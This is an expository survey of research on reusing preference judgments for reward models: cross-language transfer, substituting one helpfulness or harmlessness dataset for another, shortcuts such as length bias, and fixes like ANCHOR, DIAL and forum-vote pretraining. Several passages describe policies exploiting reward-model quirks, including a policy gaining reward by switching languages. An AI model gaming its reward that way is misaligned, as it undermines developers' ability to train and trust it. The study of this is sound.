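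There is little direct evidence for this. The researchers fitted a linear regression that predicted a reward model's scores from the words in each summary, ignoring their order. It explained 65% of the variation when the reward model scored its own language and 63% when it scored another, a small difference in the predicted direction. They also machine-translated the ratings data into the target language and trained new reward models on the translations, which contain the same judgments in words that the policy can exploit. These models had an average win rate of 57.5%, slightly below the 58.8% for direct transfer. The researchers acknowledge that translation errors could also explain that difference.

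Differences in reward model quality are a simpler explanation for most of the 17 wins. The English reward model gave the best result in all six languages, and the Russian one gave the worst in five. If quality mattered and a shared language did not, the better of any two reward models would win in both of their languages. Foreign reward models would then win exactly half of the 30 cases, close to the 17 they won. The averages are also nearly equal, at 58.7% for native reward models and 58.8% for foreign ones. Even with reinforcement learning, which gives a policy more opportunity to exploit quirks, GPT-4's verdicts average 59.0% for native reward models and 58.4% for foreign ones.

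One result does favor the exploitation account. On held-out ratings, the native reward models were right 70.2% of the time on average, compared with 66.7% for the foreign ones, but this advantage did not lead to better summaries. Some of what the native models had learned about the ratings apparently did not help them pick a good summary, as one would expect if it consisted of quirks.

The multilingual part of the HelpSteer3 collection covers 13 languages other than English. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on that part and another on the English parts, then tested both on RM-Bench, an English benchmark. The model trained on other languages scored 82.4% and the English one 79.9%. Answer length explains much of the difference. When the researchers replaced the worse answer with a longer version of itself, the English model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the other model's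 fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The English model seems to have learned a stronger preference for longer answers, although the vendors and prompts also differed between the two sets of judgments.

The reward model from other languages was more accurate than the English one, but training with it improved Llama 3.3 70B less. The model scored 62.4 on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, before this training. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 69.8 with the reward model from other languages and to 87.0 with the English one. Each policy was trained on the prompts that came with its reward model's data, so the first was trained mainly on prompts in languages other than English.

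### What failed to predict success

Wu and colleagues used the summaries to test several ways of predicting which source language will work, and nearly all of them failed.

Accuracy, the most obvious candidate, was a weak predictor of which source language would help most. For each target language, the researchers ranked the source languages by how accurately their reward models classified held-out ratings, and again by how much those models improved the policy. The rank correlation between the two lists averaged about 0.1, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Malik and colleagues found a much stronger link for best-of-n, but their reward models varied widely in quality, while most of the models here differed by only a few points.

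Similarity between languages also did not predict how well judgments transferred. In reinforcement learning, English summaries gained most from Vietnamese ratings, although the two languages are unrelated. The researchers also tested whether transfer worked better between languages that shared any of 123 features of grammar and sound from the *World Atlas of Language Structures*. Four features were significant at the usual 5% level, fewer than the six or so expected by chance, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. How common a language was in the base model's training text did not predict success either, and neither did how far reinforcement learning had moved the policy from its starting point.

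With only six languages, these tests could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also list the number of judgments among the predictors that failed, but the summarization data could hardly have shown its influence, since five of the six languages had between 7,679 and 8,741 ratings. English had 14,031 and did best in the table above. The dialogue data varied much more in size, with about 22,000 pairs in English, 13,700 in Spanish and 2,600 in Russian, and both model judges ranked the three reward models in that order for every target language. Human judges compared only the English and Spanish reward models, and slightly preferred the results of the Spanish one. The number of judgments remains a plausible predictor.

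For best-of-n, a source language that worked well for one target language usually worked well for the others, so a developer can choose a source based on its results for other targets. Those results may not hold for another training method. According to GPT-4's judgments, the Vietnamese reward model was among the weakest in best-of-n but the strongest in reinforcement learning. Pooling two source languages did not help much. A reward model trained on German and English ratings together performed about as well as one trained on English ratings alone.

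### Original English judgments or translated ones

Many developers would rather translate an English dataset than apply an English reward model directly. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared the two options in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*. They combined 86,000 English preference pairs from five datasets, machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained reward models on each version. On a translated benchmark, the English reward models were more accurate than the target-language ones in all four languages, by 2.6 to 6.0 points.

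The average hides a large difference between categories in Chinese. With Llama 3.2 3B as the base, the English reward model was 26.7 points better on reasoning but 14.0 points worse on ordinary chat. The reasoning category includes programs in several programming languages, which machine translation can easily damage. Without that category, the English reward models would have been 2 to 3 points behind in Chinese. The study mainly compares original text with translated text, so it does not show that English judgments are better than judgments by native speakers of the target language.

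Hong and colleagues offer a different explanation, that training on English disturbs the base model least. They gave each reward model the same passage in five languages and collected its five internal vectors as the rows of a matrix. They then computed

$$f = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_5}$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the matrix's singular values, in descending order. If $f$ is close to 1, the five vectors point in almost the same direction, so the model has largely stopped distinguishing the languages. English training kept $f$ closest to its original value and Korean training raised it most. This fits the accuracies, but noisy translations could have caused both the disturbance and the lower accuracy.

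The advantage carried over to policy training. The researchers sampled four responses to each of 10,000 translated prompts, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained Qwen 2.5 7B on these pairs with DPO. With labels from the English reward model, the largest gain in win rate over the policy before DPO was 9.3 points, in Spanish. These labels beat those from the target-language reward models in three of the four languages and tied in Chinese.

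Translation is riskier for the examples that a policy imitates. When Wu and colleagues used English ratings for Turkish summaries, best-of-n won 67.2% of comparisons if the policy had imitated real Turkish summaries, but 47.1% if it had imitated English summaries translated into Turkish. Translation errors explain only a minor part of the drop, since real Turkish summaries translated into English and back still gave 61.7%. The English examples also came from different publications and had a different style. As in the move from Reddit to news, the ratings were most useful after the policy had been trained on real examples of the target task.

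*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated about 2,900 test pairs into 23 languages to measure how much worse 25 models judge outside English. Language models that state a verdict in words lost 3 points on average compared with English, while reward models that output a score, and the scores implied by DPO policies, lost more than 8. For the ten best models, the average loss was about 6 points in chat and safety but only 2.3 in reasoning, where a correct answer is correct in any language. Better translations of the same test raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points, so part of the measured loss comes from the test itself. *CroCo* (2026) reports that a newer reward model with 8 billion parameters outperforms the original baselines.

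### Languages with little text online

All the languages so far have plenty of text for a base model to learn from. Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, translated three English preference datasets into four Indian languages, three of which have very little. On safety pairs, a reward model with 8 billion parameters was right 62.5% of the time in Odia, 54.3% in Bodo, 47.9% in Manipuri and 43.8% in Santali. When a request in Bodo asked for help hotwiring cars, the model scored the unsafe answer higher (−2.45) than the safe one (−3.64). The pairs kept their original English labels, so these errors arose because the model understood the languages too poorly to apply what it had learned, not because speakers of Bodo or Santali have different preferences.

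Ghosal and colleagues improved accuracy without retraining the reward model. Before the reward model scores a response, a separate search model adds good and bad examples from related languages with more text, such as Hindi and Bengali, to the prompt. Accuracy rose to 64.3% in Bodo and 67.9% in Santali. The search model has to learn from labeled responses in the target language, so this is not zero-shot transfer. They did not test whether training on the more accurate scores would produce a better policy.

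Policies run into the same limit. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, took 3,000 English pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4 instead of people, and translated them into five languages. They trained policies on the English and translated pairs together, first with DPO and then with a method of their own, CRPO. These are the win rates for Llama 3 8B against the same model after supervised fine-tuning alone, in percent:

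| | Chinese | Indonesian | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.4 | 60.4 | 66.0 | 47.0 | 36.9 |
| CRPO | 62.4 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 62.2 | 55.7 |

In Swahili and Bengali, preference training with DPO made the policy worse than it was without the judgments, a case of negative transfer. Lee and colleagues attribute this to unstable training when a model is weak in a language. CRPO gives the model four responses to each prompt and trains it to rank them in this order: chosen in the target language, chosen in English, rejected in the target language, rejected in English. The English responses show the difference between good and bad answers in a language the model handles well, while the ranking still favors answers in the user's language. CRPO did not work for every model, and Llama 2 7B still won only 36.8% of comparisons in Bengali.

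The language of the prompt also affects results. In one *CroCo* experiment with DPO, the prompt was in the language of the rejected response and the chosen response was in a different one. Results were worse in six of seven languages than when the prompt and chosen response were in the same language, by as much as 4.7 points in French. Such pairs may teach a policy to answer in the wrong language.

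Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which needs no preference judgments, shows a similar pattern. According to *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), much of the gain from training in one language carries over to others, and English is often not the best source. For two of the models, training in Bengali helped Chinese most. Transfer was weaker for Swahili and Telugu, where training data in the language itself made a larger difference.

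### The same answer, a different score

A reward model may give higher scores in some languages than in others, even when it ranks the answers correctly in every language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models identical content in 23 languages and found higher scores in languages with less text online. For reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81.

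The Bradley-Terry loss allows all the scores in one language to shift together, since adding a constant to every score in Hindi leaves the loss unchanged. The shift does not show up in pairwise accuracy, and it does not affect best-of-n when all the responses are in one language.

A reward model that ranks answers correctly in each language can still fail as a filter if every language shares one cutoff. One reward model scored a bad answer to a loaded question about free speech −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. It scored the better answer higher in both languages, but a filter with a single cutoff blocked the bad answer in English and let it through in Ukrainian. Across languages, the share of responses that passed the same cutoff differed by up to 43 percentage points. A separate cutoff for each language would help, but users can mix languages in one prompt. When Zhou and colleagues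 put Hindi content inside English sentences, a standard language-identification tool labeled 44% of the prompts as English. They also warn that in reinforcement learning a policy could get more reward by switching languages.

### When the standard changes with the language

Reusing preference judgments across languages assumes that a good response is still good in translation. Wu and colleagues state this assumption and expect transfer to work less well on tasks that depend on culture. For example, an email to a professor that opens with her first name may be friendly in American English but rude in Korean. Even a reward model that processes Korean perfectly would misjudge the Korean email if it applied the American judgment.

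Translated benchmarks can't reveal such errors because they treat the original label as correct in every language. When Gureja and colleagues asked Spanish speakers to judge a sample of their pairs, the choices matched the original labels 80.0% of the time. The researchers traced most disagreements to annotators who chose a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal in the safety category. Agreement rose to 98.0% after the researchers filtered the items and conferred with the annotators. Resolving disagreements this way is reasonable for a safety test with a fixed rule, but the benchmark still measures how well a model reproduces English judgments in other languages. The researchers also found pairs on which the preference reversed between languages, and they note that the benchmark does not specifically test for these reversals.

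Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built CARB, a test with questions about everyday knowledge, values, safety and idioms in ten cultures. The reward model must pick the one appropriate answer out of four. The researchers produced the wrong answers by giving language models reference material that did not match the question's culture. Reward models did well on safety and worst on values, where their results also varied most between cultures.

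High accuracy on translated general questions gave little indication of how well a reward model would do on CARB. Two models scored about 80% on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of M-RewardBench. On CARB, one scored 40.9%, and the other, which Zhang and colleagues had trained partly on cultural judgments, scored 78.8%. The researchers also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning and tested the resulting policies on cultural tasks. Accuracy on M-RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on CARB explained more than 60%.

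CARB takes its correct answers from reference works and surveys, so it mostly tests a reward model's knowledge of a culture. It does not measure whether people from that culture would make the same choices as the original raters. *CRISP* (2026) describes a reward model for harder cases, where the situation implies a cultural norm that the prompt doesn't mention.

Zhang and colleagues also tested what the scores depend on. They edited answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures, changing either the central cultural fact or only the surface, by rewording the answer, translating it or deleting the culture's name. The best reward models' scores changed mainly when the fact changed. The weaker models' scores changed more with the surface edits, so a wrong description of a Chinese custom could keep a high score as long as it still mentioned China.

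## One helpfulness or harmlessness dataset reused in place of another

Developers can download several large datasets of helpfulness judgments. If they all recorded the same standard, the choice between them would hardly matter. Le and colleagues tested this with three datasets of helpfulness judgments and three of harmlessness judgments. They used each dataset as the source and the other two with the same label as targets.

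### What the labels stand for

The helpfulness datasets are Anthropic Helpful, UltraFeedback and Nvidia's HelpSteer3. For Anthropic Helpful, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for advice or assistance and chose the more helpful of two replies, considering quality, completeness and factual accuracy. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback by scoring the responses on several criteria. Preferred responses average 56 tokens in Anthropic Helpful, 275 in UltraFeedback and 389 in HelpSteer3.

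The harmlessness datasets are Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL, and their standards differ more. For Anthropic Harmless, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and then marked the more harmful of two, but Anthropic gave them no definition of harm. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, examined the result. Some workers had asked about violent crimes, while another had asked what the chatbot would write in alphabet soup. The researchers read about 4,200 of the conversations that workers had preferred as less harmful:

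- In 11.8%, the chatbot refused or explained why the subject was harmful.
- In 44.5%, it simply failed, for example by repeating the question or printing symbols.
- In 43.7%, the preferred reply was itself harmful, and the worker chose it because the other was worse.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2025) introduced a dataset of the same name that labels answers by 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. The dataset also separates preferences about harmlessness from preferences about helpfulness.

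*RAIL in the Wild* (Verma, Prasun and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework that RAIL is named after. Safety is only one of its eight dimensions, which also include transparency, inclusivity and "user impact". The framework scores conversations by the values that an AI model finds in them, not by asking people to compare two replies, so RAIL's labels may not be human judgments in the usual sense.

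The datasets also differ in what their conversations are about. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined conversations in which users make claims. Most of these claims are factual in Anthropic's data, while Community Alignment, a newer dataset, has relatively more claims about morality, relationships and how users see themselves.

### Each dataset tested on the others

The headline results of Le and colleagues concern students trained on a smaller teacher's labels, the setup mentioned earlier. It is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves, with teachers of 1 to 2 billion parameters and students of 8 billion. For the reuse of preference data, a comparison in the paper's appendix is more informative. There the 8-billion-parameter models learned directly from each dataset's own labels. These are the pairwise accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent:

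| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5 | 92.6 | 90.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9 | 89.3 | 81.2 |
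| RAIL | 70.2 | 96.5 | 91.1 |

The worst result for helpfulness came from using HelpSteer3 in place of Anthropic Helpful. A reward model trained on HelpSteer3 was 79.3% accurate on HelpSteer3 but 61.0% accurate on Anthropic Helpful. Part of this drop occurred because Anthropic's judgments are harder to predict, since even a reward model trained on them reached only 72.6%. The other 11.7 points came from training on the wrong dataset. Always picking the longer reply would do almost as well as the HelpSteer3 reward model, because the longer reply is preferred in 59% of the Anthropic Helpful pairs. With Qwen3 8B, the other model in the study, the HelpSteer3 reward model scored 58.4%, no better than the length rule.

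Harmlessness judgments mostly transferred better than helpfulness judgments. Averaged over both models, training on another dataset with the same label lowered accuracy by 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. On PKU-SafeRLHF's test pairs, a reward model trained on RAIL was right 96.5% of the time and one trained on Anthropic Harmless 92.6%, compared with 89.3% for one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. The order was the same with Qwen. The amount of data does not explain this, because RAIL has fewer than a third as many training pairs as PKU-SafeRLHF.

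In the opposite direction, PKU-SafeRLHF was a poor substitute for the other two. Perhaps many of its pairs contrast a clearly safe answer with a clearly unsafe one, so that almost any notion of harm would order them correctly but training on them would teach little about close calls. Anthropic Harmless has many choices between two bad replies, which would also explain why even training on its own data reached only 72.5% there. This does not explain why training on PKU-SafeRLHF was worse for its own test pairs, though noisy training labels may. Anthropic's judgments were still useful on other datasets despite the missing definition of harm.

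The same figures show how much of the loss in the headline experiments comes from the teacher's imperfect labels. Let $A_S(T)$ be the accuracy on target $T$ of a large model trained on the labels of source $S$, and $\tilde A_S(T)$ the accuracy of a student trained on the teacher's labels for $S$. The student's distance from a model trained on the target has two parts:

$$A_T(T) - \tilde A_S(T) = \underbrace{A_T(T) - A_S(T)}_{\text{change of dataset}} + \underbrace{A_S(T) - \tilde A_S(T)}_{\text{weaker labels}}$$

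On average, changing the dataset led to a loss of 5.22 points, and the weaker labels led to a loss of 1.15. A developer with perfect copies of the source labels would therefore still see most of this loss.

### What reward models memorize

A reward model that has learned shortcuts can fail on a new dataset even if the raters there apply the same standard. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked for such shortcuts in PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets in which people from varied backgrounds rated replies to their own prompts.

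The researchers compared how well a reward model handles a pair when the pair is in its training data and when it is not. They drew 25 training subsets from each dataset and trained a separate reward model on each. Every pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from five. All the judgments of one person went in or out together, so that a reward model could not learn that person's tastes from other pairs. For each pair, they then calculated

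$$\text{memorization} = \mathbb{E}\big[p \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p \mid \text{pair left out}\big]$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the rater's actual choice. Suppose $p$ averages 0.9 over the 20 reward models that saw a pair and 0.3 over the five that did not. The memorization score is 0.6, and the low second figure means that the rule learned from other pairs points the wrong way.

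To find out what such pairs have in common, the researchers described each response with 84 features, such as its length, its politeness and whether it complied with the request. They trained a small neural network to predict the scores from these features and from what the datasets record about raters and models. The network explained 39% of the variation in memorization in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment.

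In PRISM, the most important feature was which of 21 language models had written each response. The reward models were not given the names, but they had learned which writing styles raters tended to like. When a usually popular model had lost, they got the pair right mainly by memorizing it in training, and they did badly on unseen pairs of this kind. Relying on style works within PRISM because the popular models do write better answers on average, but it is of little use on data from other models, such as the 17 that wrote the HelpSteer3 responses. An ordinary test on held-out PRISM pairs cannot reveal this problem, because the same 21 models wrote those pairs and relying on style raises accuracy there too.

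All the responses in Community Alignment come from a single model, which rules out that shortcut. Here the reward models were much less accurate on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and other raters in their English or choice of topics. Almost all of the group had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and the researchers conclude that the reward models had memorized signs of how the dataset was collected. But because of this overlap, they can't separate the effects of recruitment and education. The lower accuracy could instead reflect a real difference in what people with less schooling want from a chatbot.

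In both datasets, the reward models also relied too much on length. They scored longer and more complex responses higher on unseen pairs and had to memorize the exceptions. In PRISM, the most heavily memorized pairs often had a very short preferred response, sometimes a single word. The reward models were similarly biased toward responses that complied with the request, and had to memorize the cases where raters preferred a refusal. A reward model with that bias would probably do badly on harmlessness data, where the better response is often a refusal.

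In all three helpfulness datasets, the preferred response is the longer one in 56 to 59% of pairs, so length alone cannot explain the losses when one is reused in place of another. In the harmlessness datasets, the preferred response is longer in only 34 to 43% of pairs, so a model that learned to use length as a shortcut on one type of data would tend to pick the wrong response on the other.

Much of the reward models' memorization also involved pairs in which the rater clearly preferred one response. Ideally, the models would learn a general rule for these pairs and memorize only the subtle cases. Verhoeven and colleagues attribute the pattern to the Bradley-Terry loss, which a model can keep lowering by pushing the two scores in an easy pair further apart. The training loss for PRISM included the strength of each preference, which alone could have caused the pattern, but the pattern also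 appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss did not include preference strength.

The study's estimate for each left-out pair is rough because it comes from only five reward models, and the analysis finds associations, not causes. The main experiments used a model with 1 billion parameters, though one with 3 billion gave similar results on PRISM. The study also did not test its reward models on other datasets, so the link from memorized shortcuts to the failures in the tables above is a plausible inference.

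### Giving less weight to pairs that teach shortcuts

Reward models can also learn shortcuts from HelpSteer3, the source dataset in the worst helpfulness transfer. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 4B reward model on it and tested the model on the hard part of RM-Bench, where superficial cues are a poor guide to quality. Its accuracy was 41.3%, below chance, so the cues it had learned must have favored the wrong answer.

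Their remedy is to identify the pairs that encourage this and give them less weight. Before training, simple rules produce altered versions of each chosen response, with the same content but neutral formatting, tone or wordiness. During training, the current reward model scores these versions too. Let $m$ be the score difference between the chosen and rejected response, and $m_k$ the difference when altered version $k$ replaces the chosen one. The sensitivity of the pair is

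$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |m - m_k| + \mu \cdot \frac{\#\{k : m_k < 0\}}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of altered versions. The first term measures how far the surface edits move the score difference, and the second adds a penalty, with weight $\mu$, for the share of edits that reverse the preference. The pair then enters the Bradley-Terry loss with the weight $\max(0.1,\, 1-s)$. A pair with a sensitivity of 0.3 keeps 70% of its influence, and no pair falls below 10%.

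Accuracy on the hard pairs rose to 50.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The weights must be updated as the model learns. When Liu and colleagues calculated them only once, before training, the smaller model's overall accuracy was 66.4%, below the 69.0% it reached without reweighting. The method also requires knowing which features are superficial. A rule can remove bold type from a response, but it cannot make the response look as if a different language model wrote it.

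### Anchoring representations

Le and colleagues propose a fix, ANCHOR, that doesn't require a list of shortcuts. A language model represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers, and a reward model calculates its score from these representations. Pretraining has already given the representations information that is useful for judging many kinds of answers. Training on one preference dataset may overwrite some of this information with features that matter only for that dataset. ANCHOR therefore penalizes the reward model for moving its representations far from their starting values.

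Before training, the researchers make a frozen copy of the pretrained student. The student and the copy both read every response. For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the distance between their representations in the last layer is

$$D(x,y) = \frac{1}{T\,d}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|h_t - h_t^{\mathrm{ref}}\big\|^2$$

where $h_t$ is the student's representation of token $t$, $h_t^{\mathrm{ref}}$ the copy's, and $d$ how many numbers each contains. The student then minimizes

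$$L = -\big[q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\big] + \lambda\,\big[D(x,A) + D(x,B)\big]$$

Here $q$ is the teacher's probability that response $A$ is better than $B$, and $p$ is the student's. The first part is smallest when $p$ equals $q$. The second part keeps the representations of both responses near the pretrained ones. Training takes about 14% longer, but the researchers discard the copy afterward, so the finished reward model needs no more compute to run.

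ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other ways of training on a teacher's labels. This somewhat overstates its advantage, because the total counts each of the 24 source-target results twice, once as the gain over the teacher and once as that gain minus any loss on the source. ANCHOR had the highest target accuracy of the four methods in 11 of the 24 cases. Its largest improvement over plain training was for Llama, from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, where accuracy rose from 54.4% to 61.2%. In the reverse direction, it lowered accuracy from 68.9% to 66.3%.

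Anchoring also helped the reward models choose responses. When the Llama reward models trained on HelpSteer3 picked the best of four UltraFeedback responses, they were right 45.2% of the time without anchoring and 48.9% with it. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback itself, without anchoring, was right 53.6% of the time.

Too much anchoring prevents the student from learning the preferences. The weakest of the three penalties tested worked best, so an even weaker one might have worked better. Simpler ways to limit training, such as stopping early, gave part of the benefit.

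Anchoring mainly reduced the loss caused by the teacher's labels, from 1.15 points to 0.23. Most of the loss from changing datasets remained, and the students still scored 5.45 points below models trained on the target dataset. When Qwen was transferred from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, the anchored student scored 56.8%, below its teacher's 59.4%, and neither other penalties nor anchoring different layers solved the problem.

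Another experiment suggests that keeping representations in place is not enough because it cannot supply comparisons that the source data lacks. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) froze a Llama model and trained only a final scoring layer on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, including Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF. It tested all four reward models on the same UltraFeedback pairs. Their accuracy depended partly on how well the training comparisons covered the kinds of comparisons in the test.

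### Making source and target indistinguishable

Domain Invariant Alignment for Language (DIAL) is the method of Wu and Choudhury mentioned earlier, which also trains on unjudged texts from the target. It adds two small parts to a language model. One calculates the reward. The other, the critic, gives each text a number $d(x,y)$ and learns to make the average number for source texts as different as possible from the average for target texts:

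$$W = \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[d(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[d(x,y)\big]$$

The critic could make $W$ arbitrarily large by scaling up its outputs, so a penalty limits how quickly they may change from one representation to another. With this limit, the largest possible $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance the source representations must move for their distribution to match the target's.

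Each round of training first improves the critic while the language model stays fixed. Then the critic stays fixed, and the language model and the reward part learn to minimize

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big) + \lambda W$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss on the source judgments, and the second trains the language model to produce representations from which the critic can't distinguish source from target. If training succeeds, a good Korean answer has a representation close to those of good English answers and receives a similar reward, even though nobody has judged any Korean answers.

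Wu and Choudhury tested the method on four kinds of change with Gemma 2B, a small Google model:

| Source and target | Source labels only | DIAL | With target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English forum answers to Korean, Thai and Chinese translations | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formally rewritten forum answers to the originals | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labeled safety examples to the whole dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
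| Parts of student essays to whole essays (rank correlation with human scores) | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

For the translations, DIAL did as well as training on labels in the target language. But the researchers created the first two changes by translating or rewriting a dataset, and the third stayed within one dataset, so source and target shared a single standard in all three. Only the essay test used two separately scored collections, and there DIAL closed about a seventh of the gap to a model trained on target labels. A simpler method, which also trains the model to imitate the preferred source texts, did slightly better at 0.562. Whole essays differ from short fragments in many ways, so the weak result may not be due to a difference in scoring standards.

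DIAL can remove some shortcuts. In a toy experiment, the reward model had to find the odd one out among five foods. If every source list contains four fruits and one other item, a model can learn to choose whatever is not a fruit, which fails on a list of four snacks and an apple. Averaged over 20 combinations of food groups, accuracy on the target was 31.8% with training on the source alone and 55.9% with DIAL, while guessing would give 20%.

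DIAL can also help when the responses change during reinforcement learning. Wu and Choudhury treated the policy's newest responses as the target and updated the reward model after every round. Compared with using a fixed reward model, this taught the policy more quickly when to refuse and when to comply.

But a model can make two sets of texts indistinguishable and still learn a rule that fails on the target. In the researchers' example, the source lists each contain four fruits and one vegetable, and the target lists each contain four vegetables and one fruit. The model could learn to avoid fruit, which is right on every source list and wrong on every target list.

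### When the standards really differ

Neither ANCHOR nor DIAL can correct a real difference in criterion between source and target, because neither uses any judgments from the target. ANCHOR uses only the source data and the pretrained model, and DIAL also uses the target texts. If two versions of a target dataset had the same texts but opposite labels, each method would therefore produce the same reward model for both. A reward model that was right on 66% of pairs in one version would be right on 34% in the other. The theoretical guarantee for DIAL excludes this case by assuming that one true reward function applies to both source and target.

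Anchoring can preserve knowledge that training on the source data would have erased, and DIAL can help a reward model recognize the kind of quality it has already learned in unfamiliar text. Both help when the target raters would have agreed with the source raters, but if they would have disagreed, transferring the source standard more faithfully can make results worse.

A conflict between standards may explain Qwen's results when it was trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. The training methods that fit HelpSteer3 better mostly did worse on Anthropic Helpful. SEAM, a method in which the large model writes reasons based on general principles before the small one chooses a label, scored 64.2% on HelpSteer3 and 67.6% on Anthropic Helpful. Training on HelpSteer3's own labels gave 79.2% on HelpSteer3 but 58.4% on Anthropic Helpful. Qwen's general standard of helpfulness apparently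 matched that of Anthropic's raters better than what it learned from HelpSteer3. But Llama showed no such clear pattern, and the two datasets differ in other ways, so a conflict between standards is only one possible explanation. Having both groups of raters judge the same pairs would show whether their standards conflict.

If the standards do conflict, a developer needs either judgments from the target or a prompt that states which standard applies. Stating the standard is cheaper, but current reward models often ignore such information. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four responses in different styles to each prompt, then rewrote the prompt so that only one was appropriate. The best of 24 reward models picked the right response 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

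## Forum votes reused to train assistants

Visitors to public forums have voted on many millions of answers without being paid. Their votes are the cheapest preference data available, but they differ in almost every way from the judgments that a developer of an assistant needs, including the questions, the answers, the people judging and their reasons for judging. Developers have therefore mostly used votes for a first stage of training, called preference-model pretraining, in which a reward model learns from a large number of votes. The model then learns from a much smaller number of judgments of assistant responses, which can correct what it learned from the votes.

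### The 2021 experiment

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, proposed this stage at Anthropic. They built pairs from three public sources. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, they gave each answer the score

$$s = \mathrm{round}\big(\log_2(1+\text{upvotes})\big) + a$$

where $a$ is 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer and 0 otherwise. Answers with a negative vote count got −1. Two answers to the same question formed a pair if their scores differed. Because of the logarithm, answers with 1 and 3 votes are as far apart as answers with 63 and 127, so busy questions don't dominate. Reddit comments supplied more pairs in a similar way. On Wikipedia, the worse text came from edits that other editors had reverted.

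The researchers then fine-tuned the reward model on small target datasets, including the judgments of Reddit summaries from OpenAI's 2020 experiment and multiple-choice tests of common sense and ethics. With 500 or 5,000 target pairs, models first trained on votes did better than models that were not. The paper plots these gains as curves but doesn't summarize them in a single number. Each test used the same kind of data as the fine-tuning, so the experiment shows that training on votes reduces the number of target labels needed, but not that the resulting reward model works on other kinds of data.

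The format of the pairs affected how well they transferred. The usual ranked format applies the Bradley-Terry loss to a better text $A$ and a worse text $B$. In the binary format, each text is compared only with itself, once with a label in front calling it good and once with a label calling it bad:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(\text{good},A)-r(\text{bad},A)\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(\text{bad},B)-r(\text{good},B)\big)$$

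The binary format transferred better, although Askell and colleagues found ranking clearly better when a model learned a task directly. A possible reason is that anything the model adds to $A$'s score regardless of the label cancels out in the formula, so this training doesn't determine whether $A$ outranks $B$. The model learns to recognize good and bad answers, and the target judgments can then set the ranking without first undoing a ranking learned from the forum.

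According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose their training data, Meta first trained the reward models for Llama 2 (2023) on public datasets, including Stack Exchange and Reddit votes, while it was still collecting its own preference judgments.

### Fifteen million pairs

The 2021 work did not examine what happens as the number of votes grows. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, did so at Alibaba with the company's Qwen2.5 language models. To choose a forum, they first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three, using the ordinary ranked format. These are the pairwise accuracies on assistant responses, in percent, with no fine-tuning on assistant judgments:

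| Source of the votes | Chatbot users' choices | Correct over incorrect answers | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 |

ArmoRM, an openly available reward model built for assistants, scored 60.2% on the chatbot users' choices. Stack Exchange votes predicted those choices slightly better.

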